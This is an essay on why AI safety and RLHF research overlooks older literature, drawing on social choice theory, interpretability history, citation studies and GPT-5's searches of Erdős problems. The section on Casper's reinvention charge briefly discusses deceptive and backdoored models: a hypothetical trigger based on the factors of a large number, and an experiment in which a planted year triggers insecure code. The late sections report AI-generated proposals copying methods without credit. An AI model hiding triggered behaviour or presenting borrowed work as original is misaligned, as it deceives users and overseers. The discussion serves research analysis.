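Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, reached RLHF quite suddenly. Luise Ge and colleagues, in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), describe a "slew" of independent papers on the subject that appeared between September 2023 and May 2024, while they were working on their own. Nathan Lambert, a prominent RLHF researcher, attended a workshop on social choice in December 2023. He later wrote in his newsletter, Interconnects, that he "had no idea there were entire subfields of economics" about problems he was working on.

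The older theory doesn't fully cover reward models, because voters choose from a fixed list of candidates, whereas a reward model has to score responses nobody has compared. As a result, a reward model can break even the most basic rule of voting, that if everyone prefers one option to another, it should rank higher. Suppose every rater prefers a response of 110 words to one of 100 words, and both to one of 1,000 words. A reward model that uses only length will learn that shorter is better, because the long response dominates the fit, and will then rank the 100-word response above the 110-word one. Ge and colleagues proved that this kind of failure can occur even when a simple score of the same form would fit each rater's own preferences.

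Other voting rules give different answers in the example with A, B and C. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores puts A first. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers already do this, although it treats a 55% majority the same as a unanimous one. Nash learning looks for the policy whose responses do best against those of any other policy. It would always choose A here, but would mix several responses if the majority preferences formed a cycle. The voting rule behind it, known as a maximal lottery, has been rediscovered under at least two other names.

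*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that give raters no reason to lie. Its main example is random dictatorship, which follows the preference of one randomly chosen rater. If 55% of raters prefer A and 45% prefer B, this rule would choose A 55% of the time and B 45% of the time.

Econometricians faced a related problem in studying how people choose between products or ways of travelling. In a standard model, adding an option never changes the ratio between the shares of people choosing any two others. If half of commuters drive and half take a red bus, adding an otherwise identical blue bus should leave half driving, but the model predicts a third. The mixed logit model avoids this by letting preferences vary from person to person. *MixDPO* (2026) adapts it to direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model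 on comparisons between responses without a separate reward model.

Better rules can't recover information that raters never gave. Halpern and colleagues explain that if each rater makes only one comparison, a population that doesn't care looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing views. Under some conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to tell them apart.

Some disagreement among raters may not reflect real preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. But *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns against treating disagreement as error, since several responses to a prompt can be acceptable. A developer who filters out inconsistent raters could therefore also remove people who had good reasons to hesitate.

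### Where a simple model is enough

Developers built useful assistants with the Bradley–Terry model despite these problems. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask how that was possible when RLHF violates so many of the rules that voting theorists consider essential. They point out that usually only one person labels each pair, and prove that in this case the reward model ranks a response first if it wins all its comparisons.

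This explains less than it seems to, because the guarantee applies only to the labels, not to the population. In the earlier example, if a different randomly chosen rater labels each pair, A wins both its comparisons only about 30% of the time (0.55 × 0.55), while B wins both of its comparisons 45% of the time. In the remaining 25% or so of cases, the three labels form a cycle.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if raters' judgements vary around the average in the same way for every response, the simple model's fitted scores rank responses by their average value to raters. The model should therefore work well when people broadly agree and differ mostly through carelessness or chance. That probably describes many judgements about whether an answer is correct or a summary is clear. The model fits less well when a minority has much more at stake, when raters follow different instructions,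 or when strong optimisation turns a narrow preference into a near-certainty.

Christiano and colleagues cite no work on social choice. This hardly mattered for backflips, because everyone was judging the same goal, but it matters more for chatbots that answer contested questions for millions of people. When OpenAI used the method to make language models follow instructions in 2022, the 2009 paper on the Borda count was already available, and Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues had examined the same kind of scoring as a voting rule in 2020. Developers who knew this work could have recorded who gave each label, or asked some raters for more than one comparison, though nobody has shown how much this would have improved the resulting assistants.

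## Why older work goes uncited

Developers who trained chatbots on human preferences could have read existing voting theory, and safety researchers who used probes or patching could have cited earlier work by language researchers. One explanation for these gaps is that AI safety's interpretability researchers formed a community apart from the people already studying language models. Another is that AI researchers of every kind mostly cite recent papers. The first explanation is based mainly on testimony, and the second on citation counts.

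### Two groups studying the same models

Saphra and Wiegreffe give the fullest account of the separation. Computational linguists began publishing detailed analyses of neural language models around 2016. Their first workshop on the subject, BlackboxNLP, took place in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular at any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In 2020 the ACL added an interpretability track to its main conference.

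Most machine learning researchers paid little attention to language research. They treated image recognition as the core of the field and language as an application. Saphra examined the papers from a leading machine learning conference in 2020 and found that over three times as many cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference.

For people working on images, interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which tests like those of Adebayo and colleagues had begun to discredit. Olah's group at OpenAI proposed studying circuits instead, in a series of posts that began in March 2020. Several of the researchers then moved to Anthropic and switched to language models in 2021. This led them to questions that language researchers had already argued about for five years, such as what single neurons do and whether a correlation shows that a model uses a piece of information.

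Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that the new work adds to the old. By 2019, language researchers had described what individual attention heads do. Anthropic's work on "induction heads" then explained how pairs of heads combine to continue a repeated pattern, which excited the older research community too.

The label "mechanistic" soon stopped identifying a method. In its strictest sense, it covers only research that establishes causal mechanisms inside a network. People also use it for any study of a model's internals, for anything the newer community produces, and for interpretability research in general. In his popular guide, Neel Nanda avoided a technical definition and said that the field "feels distinct" because of its culture and research taste. Olah coined the term to exclude saliency methods, but the community now uses them too. When a label depends on who wrote a paper, it doesn't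 much help someone searching for earlier work on the same method.

### What kept them apart

Until mid-2023, researchers in the newer community mostly shared their findings on blogs, in chat groups, at invitation-only workshops, and on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where people discuss the risks of advanced AI. Many language researchers didn't know this work existed. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that safety researchers may have mistaken language researchers' absence from the forums for a lack of interest. Some safety researchers also argued against publishing, because understanding models better might help someone build more dangerous ones. Others wanted more contact with academics.

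These habits explain why linguists missed the safety work, but not why safety researchers missed the linguists' work, which was in public conference proceedings. That work wasn't obscure either. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) uses a citation graph of more than 185,000 papers, drawn from two major language conferences and the papers linked to them by citations. In the graph, interpretability papers were well cited outside their own subfield. The paper also surveyed 138 language researchers, who reported relying on findings from interpretability work. The graph can't show whether anyone on the safety forums read those papers.

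Recruitment probably mattered more. Many newcomers came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning, often because they believed language models threatened human survival. Since 2021, a training programme called MATS has been one of their main routes into the field. The language-model readings in popular tutorials went back only to 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer could finish a tutorial without encountering the older papers on probing.

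Conference reviewers might have caught some of the omissions. *Recommending Missed Citations Identified by Reviewers* (2024) covers 21,598 submissions to machine learning conferences, and reviewers named missing papers for about 35% of them. Some reviewers may have been promoting their own work, but the figure suggests that incomplete references are common well beyond AI safety. A forum post has no reviewers before publication. Readers can point out a missing citation in the comments, as they did with causal scrubbing, but by then others may have built on the post.

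Funding and the choice of conferences reinforced the separation. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, granted millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability. Mechanistic interpretability researchers preferred general machine learning conferences and their own workshops to ACL events, partly because of the ACL's former restrictions on preprints. They therefore had little practical need to satisfy reviewers from the older field.

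This history is plausible, but Saphra and Wiegreffe support it mainly with posts, tutorials and public remarks, and they don't measure how much each cause mattered. They assign papers to a community by the lead authors' backgrounds and professional networks. Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published in the older tradition by 2019, so they are describing a dispute between their own colleagues and newcomers, although they discussed the paper with Olah and Nanda as well as Belinkov.

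### Casper's charge of reinvention

Casper's 2023 point about entanglement was part of a broader complaint from within AI safety. He argued that the field's interpretability researchers had reinvented, reframed or renamed several existing lines of work, and that most of these researchers worked in a few places connected by personal ties and one forum. In an interpretability survey he co-wrote, only 4 of 21 subsections drew heavily on this community's work, though that count depends on how he and his co-authors divided up the field.

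The best two of his six main examples are the renaming of entanglement and the references to probing research missing from Burns and colleagues' paper. Both lines of work also added something new, so his complaint applies more to names and citations than to the ideas themselves.

Casper also compared explaining a circuit to program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program to meet a specification, and to translation between programming languages. Both are notoriously hard. He thought safety researchers had avoided the difficulty by studying toy problems whose solutions a person could easily write down. One commenter agreed that researchers might learn something from these fields, but thought it far too strong to call the work on circuits a reinvention of them.

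The podcast host Daniel Filan, interviewing Casper in May 2023, also objected that someone studying a network can see every weight, whereas program synthesis starts with only a description of the task. Casper agreed that seeing the weights helps in practice, but he didn't know of any proof that it makes the problem easy. He had also admitted that existing methods for turning networks into readable programs had not scaled well. The comparison is a reason to read work on program synthesis, but it doesn't show that anyone reinvented that work.

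Casper also argued that detecting deception is almost the same technical problem as detecting a backdoor, a hidden weakness that someone plants in a model so that a rare input triggers bad behaviour. A commenter called this a big stretch. A model with a backdoor behaves very differently when the trigger appears, but deception depends partly on the reasoning behind an answer and may not look unusual.

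In the interview, Casper defined deception broadly, as bad behaviour that ordinary testing is unlikely to trigger, whether or not the model is hiding it deliberately. He described a model that becomes harmful only when its input contains the factors of one very large number. Those factors are so hard to find that testers would almost certainly never try them.

This definition makes deception and backdoors similar almost automatically. But a model that slightly misled its users in every conversation would be deceptive without any rare trigger, so the commenter's objection stands. This case is also a poor example of neglect, because Casper himself wrote that many safety researchers understood the connection, and the 2024 experiment deliberately used a backdoor that made a model write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year.

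His last two examples are not really about reinvention. In one, he warns about testing parts of a network in isolation. In 2020, researchers had made random networks perform a task just by deleting some of their weights, so a small part of a network may perform a task by itself without playing that role in the whole. In the other, he complains that safety researchers rarely tried to design networks that are easier to interpret from the start. Both points are useful, but only two of the six examples support his main charge, and only in part.

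Other commenters defended reframing itself. One argued that renaming an idea or starting from scratch can help a field move forward, and that two groups working on the same topic rarely do exactly the same technical work. To support the charge, the commenter wrote, Casper should point to a specific result wrongly presented as new, or to avoidable confusion.

Casper, who comments under the name scasper, accepted that reframing can be productive but saw no evidence of a benefit in these cases. He added that the two vocabularies had confused and limited him. In the interview, he also gave an example in which two framings helped. He thought people had learned more from studying both Turing machines and the lambda calculus, two ways of defining what can be computed, than they would have from studying either alone. This example supports isolation less than it seems to, because mathematicians soon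 proved that the two definitions were equivalent and could then move results from one to the other.

Filan also pointed out that Anthropic's paper on making neurons compete had used the established term "lateral inhibition", so its researchers had evidently not reinvented the idea. Casper agreed that they probably knew of the earlier work. He worried that people who mainly read papers from a few safety-focused laboratories would hear about this technique but not the alternatives. He said this affected him too, since nobody can read all of machine learning. Citations alone can't resolve this problem, because a paper may cite older work that most of its readers never look up.

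### How old the references are

Citation counts can at least show whether AI researchers in general have turned away from older work. *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) studied 71,568 papers on language processing. About 62% of the works those papers cited had appeared in the previous five years. The share of references at least ten years old rose to about 30% in 2014, then fell to about 17.5% in 2021.

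Reference lists also grew by about 42% over those seven years. A paper with 20 references in 2014 would typically have had six old ones, while a similar paper in 2021 would have had about 28 references, five of them old. The share of old references therefore fell mostly because papers added recent references, not because they dropped old ones.

Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, compared 15 fields using about 300,000 preprints from 2013 to 2022. They averaged the age of the references in each paper, then averaged over all the papers in a field. The table shows the results in years for the four AI fields and two others:

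| Field | 2013 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 17.6 | 7.2 |
| Language | 10.9 | 6.2 |
| Computer vision | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| Machine learning | 10.9 | 7.6 |
| Data structures and algorithms | 13.0 | 14.2 |
| Differential equations | 14.9 | 17.2 |

The average for the four AI fields fell from 12.2 years to 6.7. The "artificial intelligence" category accounts for much of this, because its average was unusually high in 2013 and dropped by more than five years between 2013 and 2014. Without that category, the average still falls from about 10.5 years to 6.6. Almost all of that decline happened before 2021.

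Nguyen and Eger think that researchers are simply responding to the growth of their fields. In their data, the number of AI papers rose from about 3,000 in 2013 to 37,626 in 2022. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers a year for 20 years, and researchers choose references at random from everything published in earlier years. The average reference is then 10.5 years old. If output doubles every year for the next five years, the average falls to 5.2 years because there are many more recent papers to choose from, even though researchers still choose at random.

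If output keeps growing by a fraction g every year, the average age eventually settles at

(1 + g) / g

If output doubles every year, g is 1 and the average age of references settles at two years. Steady growth therefore keeps the average low, but the average continues to fall only while the field is adjusting to faster growth. The AI papers in Nguyen and Eger's data increased by about a third a year, which would bring the average down to about four years. The actual average was still above six, so growth is more than enough to explain the fall. This calculation probably exaggerates the effect, because some of the increase came from authors who had begun posting preprints, and authors don't choose references at random.

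Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, disagree that growth is the explanation. They took samples of 1% of the papers in each of 20 broad fields, and in some parts of computer science, from a database of about 240 million papers. Many fields had begun to cite less old work between 2015 and 2020. The decline from the peak was 12.8% in language processing, 5.5% in machine learning and 2.2% on average across the 20 fields. (They describe the 12.8% in one place as a fall in average age and in another as a fall in the share of references older than ten years.)

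Wahle and colleagues allowed for growth by dividing the average age by the logarithm of the number of papers. The decline in language processing was still 10.4%, and they concluded that growth could not explain it. But this adjustment exaggerates the decline when the number of papers grows. Suppose the average age stays at 10 years while the number of papers rises from 1,000 to 10,000. The logarithm rises by a third, so the adjusted age falls by a quarter even though the references are no younger. A correction for growth should compare the actual age with the age that growth alone would produce.

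Their correlations are better evidence. In computer science, citation age rose with the number of papers from 2000 to 2010, then fell as the number kept rising from 2010 to 2020. A larger literature therefore doesn't always mean newer references. Nguyen and Eger's explanation could still hold, because it depends on how fast a field grows, not on its size. Wahle and colleagues suggest other causes, including preprints, pressure to publish often, and reviewers who expect recent references.

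None of these studies distinguishes forgetting from other reasons an old paper goes uncited, such as a newer one having replaced it. Singh and colleagues say they can't measure "citational amnesia" directly, because an expert would have to judge which older papers were good and relevant. The studies also don't separate safety papers from the rest of AI, so they can't show whether safety researchers forget more than other AI researchers do.

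### Measuring links between communities

The closest study of links between research communities compares AI safety with AI ethics, a field more concerned with present harms such as biased decisions. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, and drew a network linking co-authors. The network included only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set, because adding the rest would have made it too sparse to analyse.

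They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same group, safety or ethics. A chain of up to five collaborations linked 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random. The two groups seem separate, but about half of the authors in the network had work that matched keywords from both fields, so the boundary is less sharp than the 83.1% suggests.

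Co-authorship is also a poor measure of what researchers read, since they can use and cite work by people they have never worked with. The study leaves out forum posts and preprints, where much of the safety community's interpretability work appeared until 2023. Most importantly, ethics researchers did not invent the methods that safety researchers are accused of reinventing. The network doesn't show how often safety researchers cite statistics, signal processing or computational linguistics.

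Broader surveys of AI safety don't answer that question either. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) reports that research activity had increased significantly since 2015. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) maps which terms appear together in titles and abstracts. Such a map can show shared topics, but it would make two groups that study the same thing under different names look further apart than they are.

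A more direct test would be to sample safety papers, ask specialists which older works each paper should have cited, and then ask its authors whether they had known of those works. That would distinguish ignorance from deliberate omission, or from a lapse like the one in the causal scrubbing article.

### Closer contact since 2024

The interpretability communities have moved closer together. Lawrence Chan helped develop causal scrubbing, and the original article on it did not cite Atticus Geiger's related work. In 2024 Chan and Geiger helped organise a workshop on mechanistic interpretability at a major machine learning conference, along with Nanda and the language researcher Mor Geva. Belinkov, who had complained about missing citations in 2023, co-wrote Sam Marks's 2024 paper on using features to make a classifier ignore gender. In 2025 Anthropic and Goodfire invited academic and industry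 researchers to a joint meeting on the next five years of interpretability, for which Potts wrote his essay on sceptical views.

Some newer papers also treat the two histories as one. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) explicitly extends the term "mechanistic interpretability" to earlier and parallel work on language and vision. *Unboxing the Black Box* includes the dispute in its history of the field, along with the newer community's defence that its detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave.

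Research communities can adopt a common name more easily than they can learn each other's literature. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that many established language researchers adopted the "mechanistic" label because it attracted students and grants. In 2023, Nanda conceded that safety researchers were engaging with general machine learning conferences but not with the specialised venues where language researchers studied the same questions.

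Literature reviews can focus on a short, recent period. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review from July 2026, covers work from 2018 onwards, with exceptions for foundational papers, and emphasises 2025 and 2026. Without an exception, the 2018 start date would exclude the first probes of sentence vectors, the k-sparse autoencoder and all the original work on sparse coding.

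## Does knowing the literature make research faster?

Leaving out older work matters only if that work would have helped. A researcher who knows what others have tried can skip experiments they have already done and avoid mistakes they have already explained. But reading takes time away from experiments, and someone who learns the established way of looking at a problem may find it harder to think of another.

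Suppose reading takes r weeks and has a probability p of saving s weeks of work. It is worth doing if

p × s > r

Someone who knew about the k-sparse autoencoder in 2023 might have saved the field about eight months, or 35 weeks, of work with a worse encoder. For a saving that large, a week of reading is worthwhile if it has more than about a 3% chance of finding the right paper. This example relies on hindsight, since most papers save nobody any time. Only the reader would have spent the week, while the whole field would have benefited, so individuals may read less than would be best for the field.

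### Read first or start first

Casper wrote in 2023 that he had often heard people in safety interpretability tell junior researchers to dive into projects and not to focus much on reading. He agreed that nothing replaces experience with projects, but thought that ignoring outside work was likely to create blind spots. One commenter added that if hundreds of people are already working on a question, someone who hasn't read their work is unlikely to find something they missed.

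The case for experimenting before reading widely is reasonable. A beginner can't easily tell which papers matter, but someone who has trained an autoencoder and seen its features stop activating has a specific question to look up. This works only if she does look it up and knows which words to search for. Neither the people who advise starting early nor those who advise reading first gave evidence about which beginners went on to do better work.

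Economists have studied a related question, which is what happens to research when scientists lose or gain access to earlier work.

### Scientists cut off by a war

When the First World War began in 1914, scientists on the two sides lost most contact with each other. Foreign journals arrived late, and international conferences stopped or admitted only one side. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their colleagues from Germany and its partners.

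Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used this break to estimate how much scientists depend on other people's research. They followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930 and counted their papers in 160 leading journals. The war disrupted everyone, so they compared scientists in fields that had relied on the enemy's best research with those in fields that had relied on research from home. Before the war, for example, 32% of American biochemists' citations to leading research went to the other side, mostly to Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists.

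The estimates imply that American biochemists' output fell by about a third relative to American biologists'. Losing access to the most-cited 1% of research did about twice as much damage as losing the top 3%. Productive scientists also lost far more papers than unproductive ones.

Citations to the enemy's recent papers fell by about 85% relative to citations to papers from home, while citations to its pre-war papers did not fall disproportionately. This suggests that scientists mostly didn't know about the new work, rather than that they read it and refused to cite it.

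The study also gives some evidence against the idea that isolation protects people from stale ways of thinking. Paper titles from the two sides became less alike after 1914, but the scientists who had relied on enemy research introduced fewer new words in their titles. Iaria and colleagues use new title words, such as "isotope" and "hormone", as a measure of new concepts. This doesn't prove that each paper was less original, because someone who publishes fewer papers will usually introduce fewer new words.

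The results are less clear about what caused the losses. Scientists who had relied on foreign research from their own side seem to have lost about half as much as those who had relied on research from the enemy side, and for the top 1% of research the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The war cut off letters, visits and conversations as well as journals.

The bigger difference from AI research is that these scientists lost access to new work they wanted to read, whereas safety researchers could download nearly everything they missed, and some of it was decades old. The study therefore doesn't estimate how much researchers lose by not reading a 1996 paper on sparse coding. It is more relevant to the separation between safety researchers and language researchers, because the probing controls and patching experiments that safety researchers overlooked were only a few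 years old. Iaria and colleagues observe that access is now easy and that the main difficulty is picking out the important research from millions of papers.

### Making earlier work easier to use

Biologists who want to build on a result often need the cells or microbes used to produce it. They can ask the original laboratory, which may be slow or reluctant, or order them from a public collection that checks and stores samples. Checking matters because HeLa, a vigorous line of cancer cells, contaminated dozens of other cell lines and cast doubt on years of research.

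Furman and Stern (2011), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, measured what such a collection adds. They studied cases where whole collections moved to a major centre for reasons unrelated to how much people used the samples. They compared citations to the associated papers before and after the move with citations to similar papers whose samples hadn't moved. Simply comparing papers with and without deposited samples would have exaggerated the benefit, because important samples are more likely to end up in a good collection.

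According to MIT News' *How research goes viral*, each group had 108 papers. Citations to the papers whose samples moved rose by 57% to 135%, depending on the estimation method. The gain was about 116% for papers in lesser-known journals and 70% for those in leading ones, perhaps because readers had more reason to doubt results from lesser-known journals.

The closest equivalents in AI are public code, data and trained models. For example, Liu and Han used Gemma Scope to compare ICA with sparse autoencoders without having to train the autoencoders themselves. But citations measure how much people use a paper, not how quickly they make progress, and some of the extra citations may have come at the expense of other papers.

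A readable summary can also make old work easier to use. Thompson and Hanley (2017), in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, tested this in a randomised experiment. They paid chemistry PhD students $100 per article to write 43 Wikipedia articles on graduate-level topics that the site did not cover. In January 2015 they uploaded a random half and held back the rest.

They then compared the wording of journal papers from the six months before the upload with papers from a six-month period starting three months after it. Later papers became more similar to the uploaded articles than to the unpublished ones. The average effect was small, about 2% of the usual similarity score, but Thompson and Hanley estimate that each article influenced about 250 papers to some extent.

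The effect was strongest in the papers' introductions and less than half as large in their methods sections. Chemists may have changed how they described their work more than what they did, although nine months is also a short time to change an experiment and publish it. In one analysis, papers cited in the uploaded articles gained 91% more citations than those cited in the unpublished articles, but a simpler regression showed no clear difference. A second experiment, with 45 articles on econometrics, had too few readers to show anything.

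This result suggests that a short article connecting two vocabularies, for example by explaining that "entangled" and "polysemantic" describe much the same thing, might within a year change how people write introductions and credit earlier work. The experiment doesn't show that such an article would speed up their research.

### More than one person can read

The amount to read also grows. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2008), the economist Benjamin Jones argues that as knowledge accumulates, researchers have to learn more before they can build on it. They can study for longer, or specialise and work in teams.

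Jones tested this on American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and inventors became more specialised. Among people who first appeared in the records between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. Fields with more accumulated knowledge had larger teams and more specialised inventors, but those inventors did not start later. Inventors seem to have coped with the extra knowledge by dividing it among themselves.

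Patents from the last century are an imperfect guide to AI, because newcomers to AI can contribute within months and new methods can make old skills unnecessary. Still, several of the better-informed safety papers, including *Towards Monosemanticity* and the ROME paper, had help from someone who already knew the older work. A newcomer who knows whom to ask may gain more from an hour with such a person than from a month of reading.

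### Waiting or forgetting

Often nobody could have used an old method sooner, so a long gap before its reuse is not necessarily a sign of neglect. Biologists found the microbe *Thermus aquaticus* in Yellowstone's hot springs in the late 1960s and preserved it in a collection, although nobody saw a practical use for it. More than 15 years later, its tolerance of heat made it essential to a new technique for copying DNA.

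In their search for late recognition, Ke and colleagues found no natural line between ordinary papers and extreme cases. Their examples suggest several different causes:

- A 1958 recipe for graphite oxide took off in 2007, probably because physicists had isolated graphene in 2004 and chemists wanted a way to make similar materials in bulk.
- A 1977 study of a small social network went almost unnoticed for about 30 years, until researchers started using the network to test algorithms that find communities.
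- A 1927 formula for the uncertainty of a proportion improves on the usual approximation, and anyone could have worked it out by hand. It took off in 1999. This looks more like neglect, unless people had been using the formula and citing a textbook.

To separate waiting from forgetting, one can start counting only when somebody could first have tried the method on the new problem:

avoidable delay = date of reuse − date when reuse first became possible

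For the k-sparse encoder, this reduces the 11-year gap to about eight months, because safety researchers had little use for the encoder before they began training sparse autoencoders. The table covers the main cases in the same way.

| Case | Older result | Reuse | Did the later authors cite it? | Known cost | Could it have happened sooner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding of activations | 1996 | 2022 | Yes | Some remedies for idle atoms worked out again | Possibly from 2018, when BERT came out |
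| k-sparse encoder | 2013 | 2024 | Yes | Up to eight months with a worse encoder | Yes, in 2023 |
| ICA on language models | 1999 | 2023, improved in 2026 | Not in 2023 | A weak baseline for almost three years | Probably, in 2023 |
| Entanglement, renamed superposition | 2012 | 2020 | Mentioned without a citation | Two vocabularies, no measured delay | Yes, it needed no new technology |
| Controls for probes | 2016 | 2023 | Not in the 2022 paper on CCS | Perhaps a year before the "Banana" test | Yes, in 2022 |
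| Activation patching | 2020 | 2022 | Yes, but a popular guide did not | Wrong credit, little or no delay | No, people were already using it |
| Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing | 2020 | 2022 | No, although they knew of it | Readers had no comparison | No real gap |
| Random-weight test | 2018 | 2025 | Yes | Teams relied on a weak score as models grew | Yes, by 2024 |
| Influence functions | 1974 | 2017, then 2023 for large models | Yes | None known | Not at that scale, without faster approximations |
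| Voting theory for reward models | 2009 | 2023 | Not in the 2017 paper on human preferences | None measured | Yes, at the latest by 2022 |

The avoidable delays whose length can be roughly estimated lasted from several months to about three years, even when the older result was decades old. These are upper limits, because an earlier attempt might not have worked. For instance, someone else might have needed a long time in 2023 to find Liu and Han's changes to ICA.

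Safety researchers lacked a reason to try sparse coding, so it doesn't fit neatly under waiting or forgetting. The superposition hypothesis supplied that reason in 2022, but the data and computers were ready earlier, as Yun and colleagues' work on BERT shows. A researcher who had read every paper on sparse coding in 2019 might still have seen no point in applying it to a transformer.

Reading the older literature would have helped most with controls. A control that uses a random network or random labels takes little computing power, and earlier papers had already explained how and why to use one. Missing a control can also do more harm than missing an algorithm, because other people build on the result before anyone runs the control.

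### Asking a model whether it is already known

In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was looking through a website of problems left by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. Problem 339 looked too easy to still be open. As Scientific American reports in *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, Sawhney gave it to ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to eleven.

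eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes a post by Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, which credited GPT-5 with solving ten "previously unsolved" problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because the model had found existing papers that he hadn't known about. Weil deleted the post. *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025), a newspaper column, treated the episode as evidence that the model had merely scraped answers off the internet.

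The papers GPT-5 found were easy to miss, as *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) explains. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page article that about 700 later works cite. The solution to problem 1043 is a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and even the paper's review in the standard database doesn't mention it. Most of the proof was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated.

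Erdős Problem 515 is the closest parallel to renaming. It concerns an integral involving one class of functions. A 1984 paper proves a more general result about another class and mentions neither Erdős nor the problem. A keyword search would have had almost nothing to match, but GPT-5 identified the problem as a special case of the paper's result.

By early 2026, according to Scientific American, AI tools had helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved, mostly by finding existing solutions in the literature, though at least two had original proofs that a model produced with little human input. Many of the problems were minor, so overlooking their solutions probably did little harm to mathematics. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later counted 652 of the 1,217 problems on the Erdős problems site as still unsolved.

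Safety researchers could search the same way, by describing what a method does instead of naming it. Judging the results would be harder. It is clear whether a theorem answers a question, but people can reasonably disagree about whether causal scrubbing is the same idea as an interchange intervention.

Researchers would also have to remember to ask a language model about earlier work. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan gave GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several wrong arguments, it produced an elegant proof of one half of the answer, and they worked out the other half themselves. They then learned that Noga Alon had posted the full answer nearly three years earlier. GPT-5 had given the same proof as Alon without mentioning him. When they later asked GPT-5 Pro what it knew about the question, it named Alon's paper.

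It is hard to tell whether a model has rediscovered a result or copied it. One can ask a human author whether she had read the earlier paper, but a model's own account would not settle whether it worked out Alon's proof itself or reproduced it from its training data.

Most of the time savings reported so far are individual estimates. The mathematician Timothy Gowers asked GPT-5 whether a set of functions had a property he needed, and in 22 seconds it gave a proof that used a lemma he had never heard of. He thought this saved him one to three hours. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* also reports his view that models had become significantly better at finding an observation he suspected was already published.

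### AI-written duplicates

Models can also repeat earlier work in new papers. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for borrowed ideas in 50 research documents written by AI. Of these, 36 were new proposals on topics the experts knew well, and 14 were examples that earlier studies had published to show what AI could do. When an expert reported a close match, Gupta and Pruthi checked it with the earlier paper's authors.

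Those authors confirmed that seven documents matched an existing method step for step and that five more took a significant part of their method from earlier papers, without credit. These twelve documents make up 24% of the total, or 36% counting cases where the authors did not reply. Five of the 14 published examples were among the confirmed cases.

The software that generated the new proposals already searched for similar papers and discarded any idea that seemed too close to one, but this removed only about 1% of the proposals. Automatic checks also performed poorly when Gupta and Pruthi had a model disguise the ideas of a single paper, even though these should be easier to catch than ideas combined from several papers.

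The experts did not examine human proposals with the same suspicion, so the study can't show that people copy less. In an earlier study, experts who were not looking for copying rated AI proposals as more novel than human ones, which suggests ratings of novelty depend heavily on what the reader is looking for. The proposals in the newer study also came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model far weaker than today's, so the 24% may not apply to current research agents.

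First Proof, a test from early 2026, shows how hard it is to guarantee that a result is new. Eleven mathematicians challenged AI systems with ten questions whose answers they had found but not yet published. They had tried the questions on models beforehand to check that the answers were not already known. A partial proof of one soon turned up in an archived copy of Martin Hairer's website. Hairer had set the question and forgotten the proof was there. Dozens of people sent in confident solutions, many of them wrong, and the organisers had to check them all.

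Easier search probably leaves a researcher with her own idea better off overall, even as the number of papers grows, because she needs to find only the few closest earlier works and can use a model to sift the extra papers. Reviewers are probably worse off, because they have to check every new paper and the automatic tools miss disguised borrowing.

Authors could do some of that work themselves. Bloom, Terence Tao and others now record on the Erdős website when a model has searched for a solution to a problem and found none. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* calls this a "soft certificate" that no solution is in print. Before announcing a method, a safety researcher could similarly describe it to a model without using its new name and ask for the closest earlier work, then publish the results with the paper.
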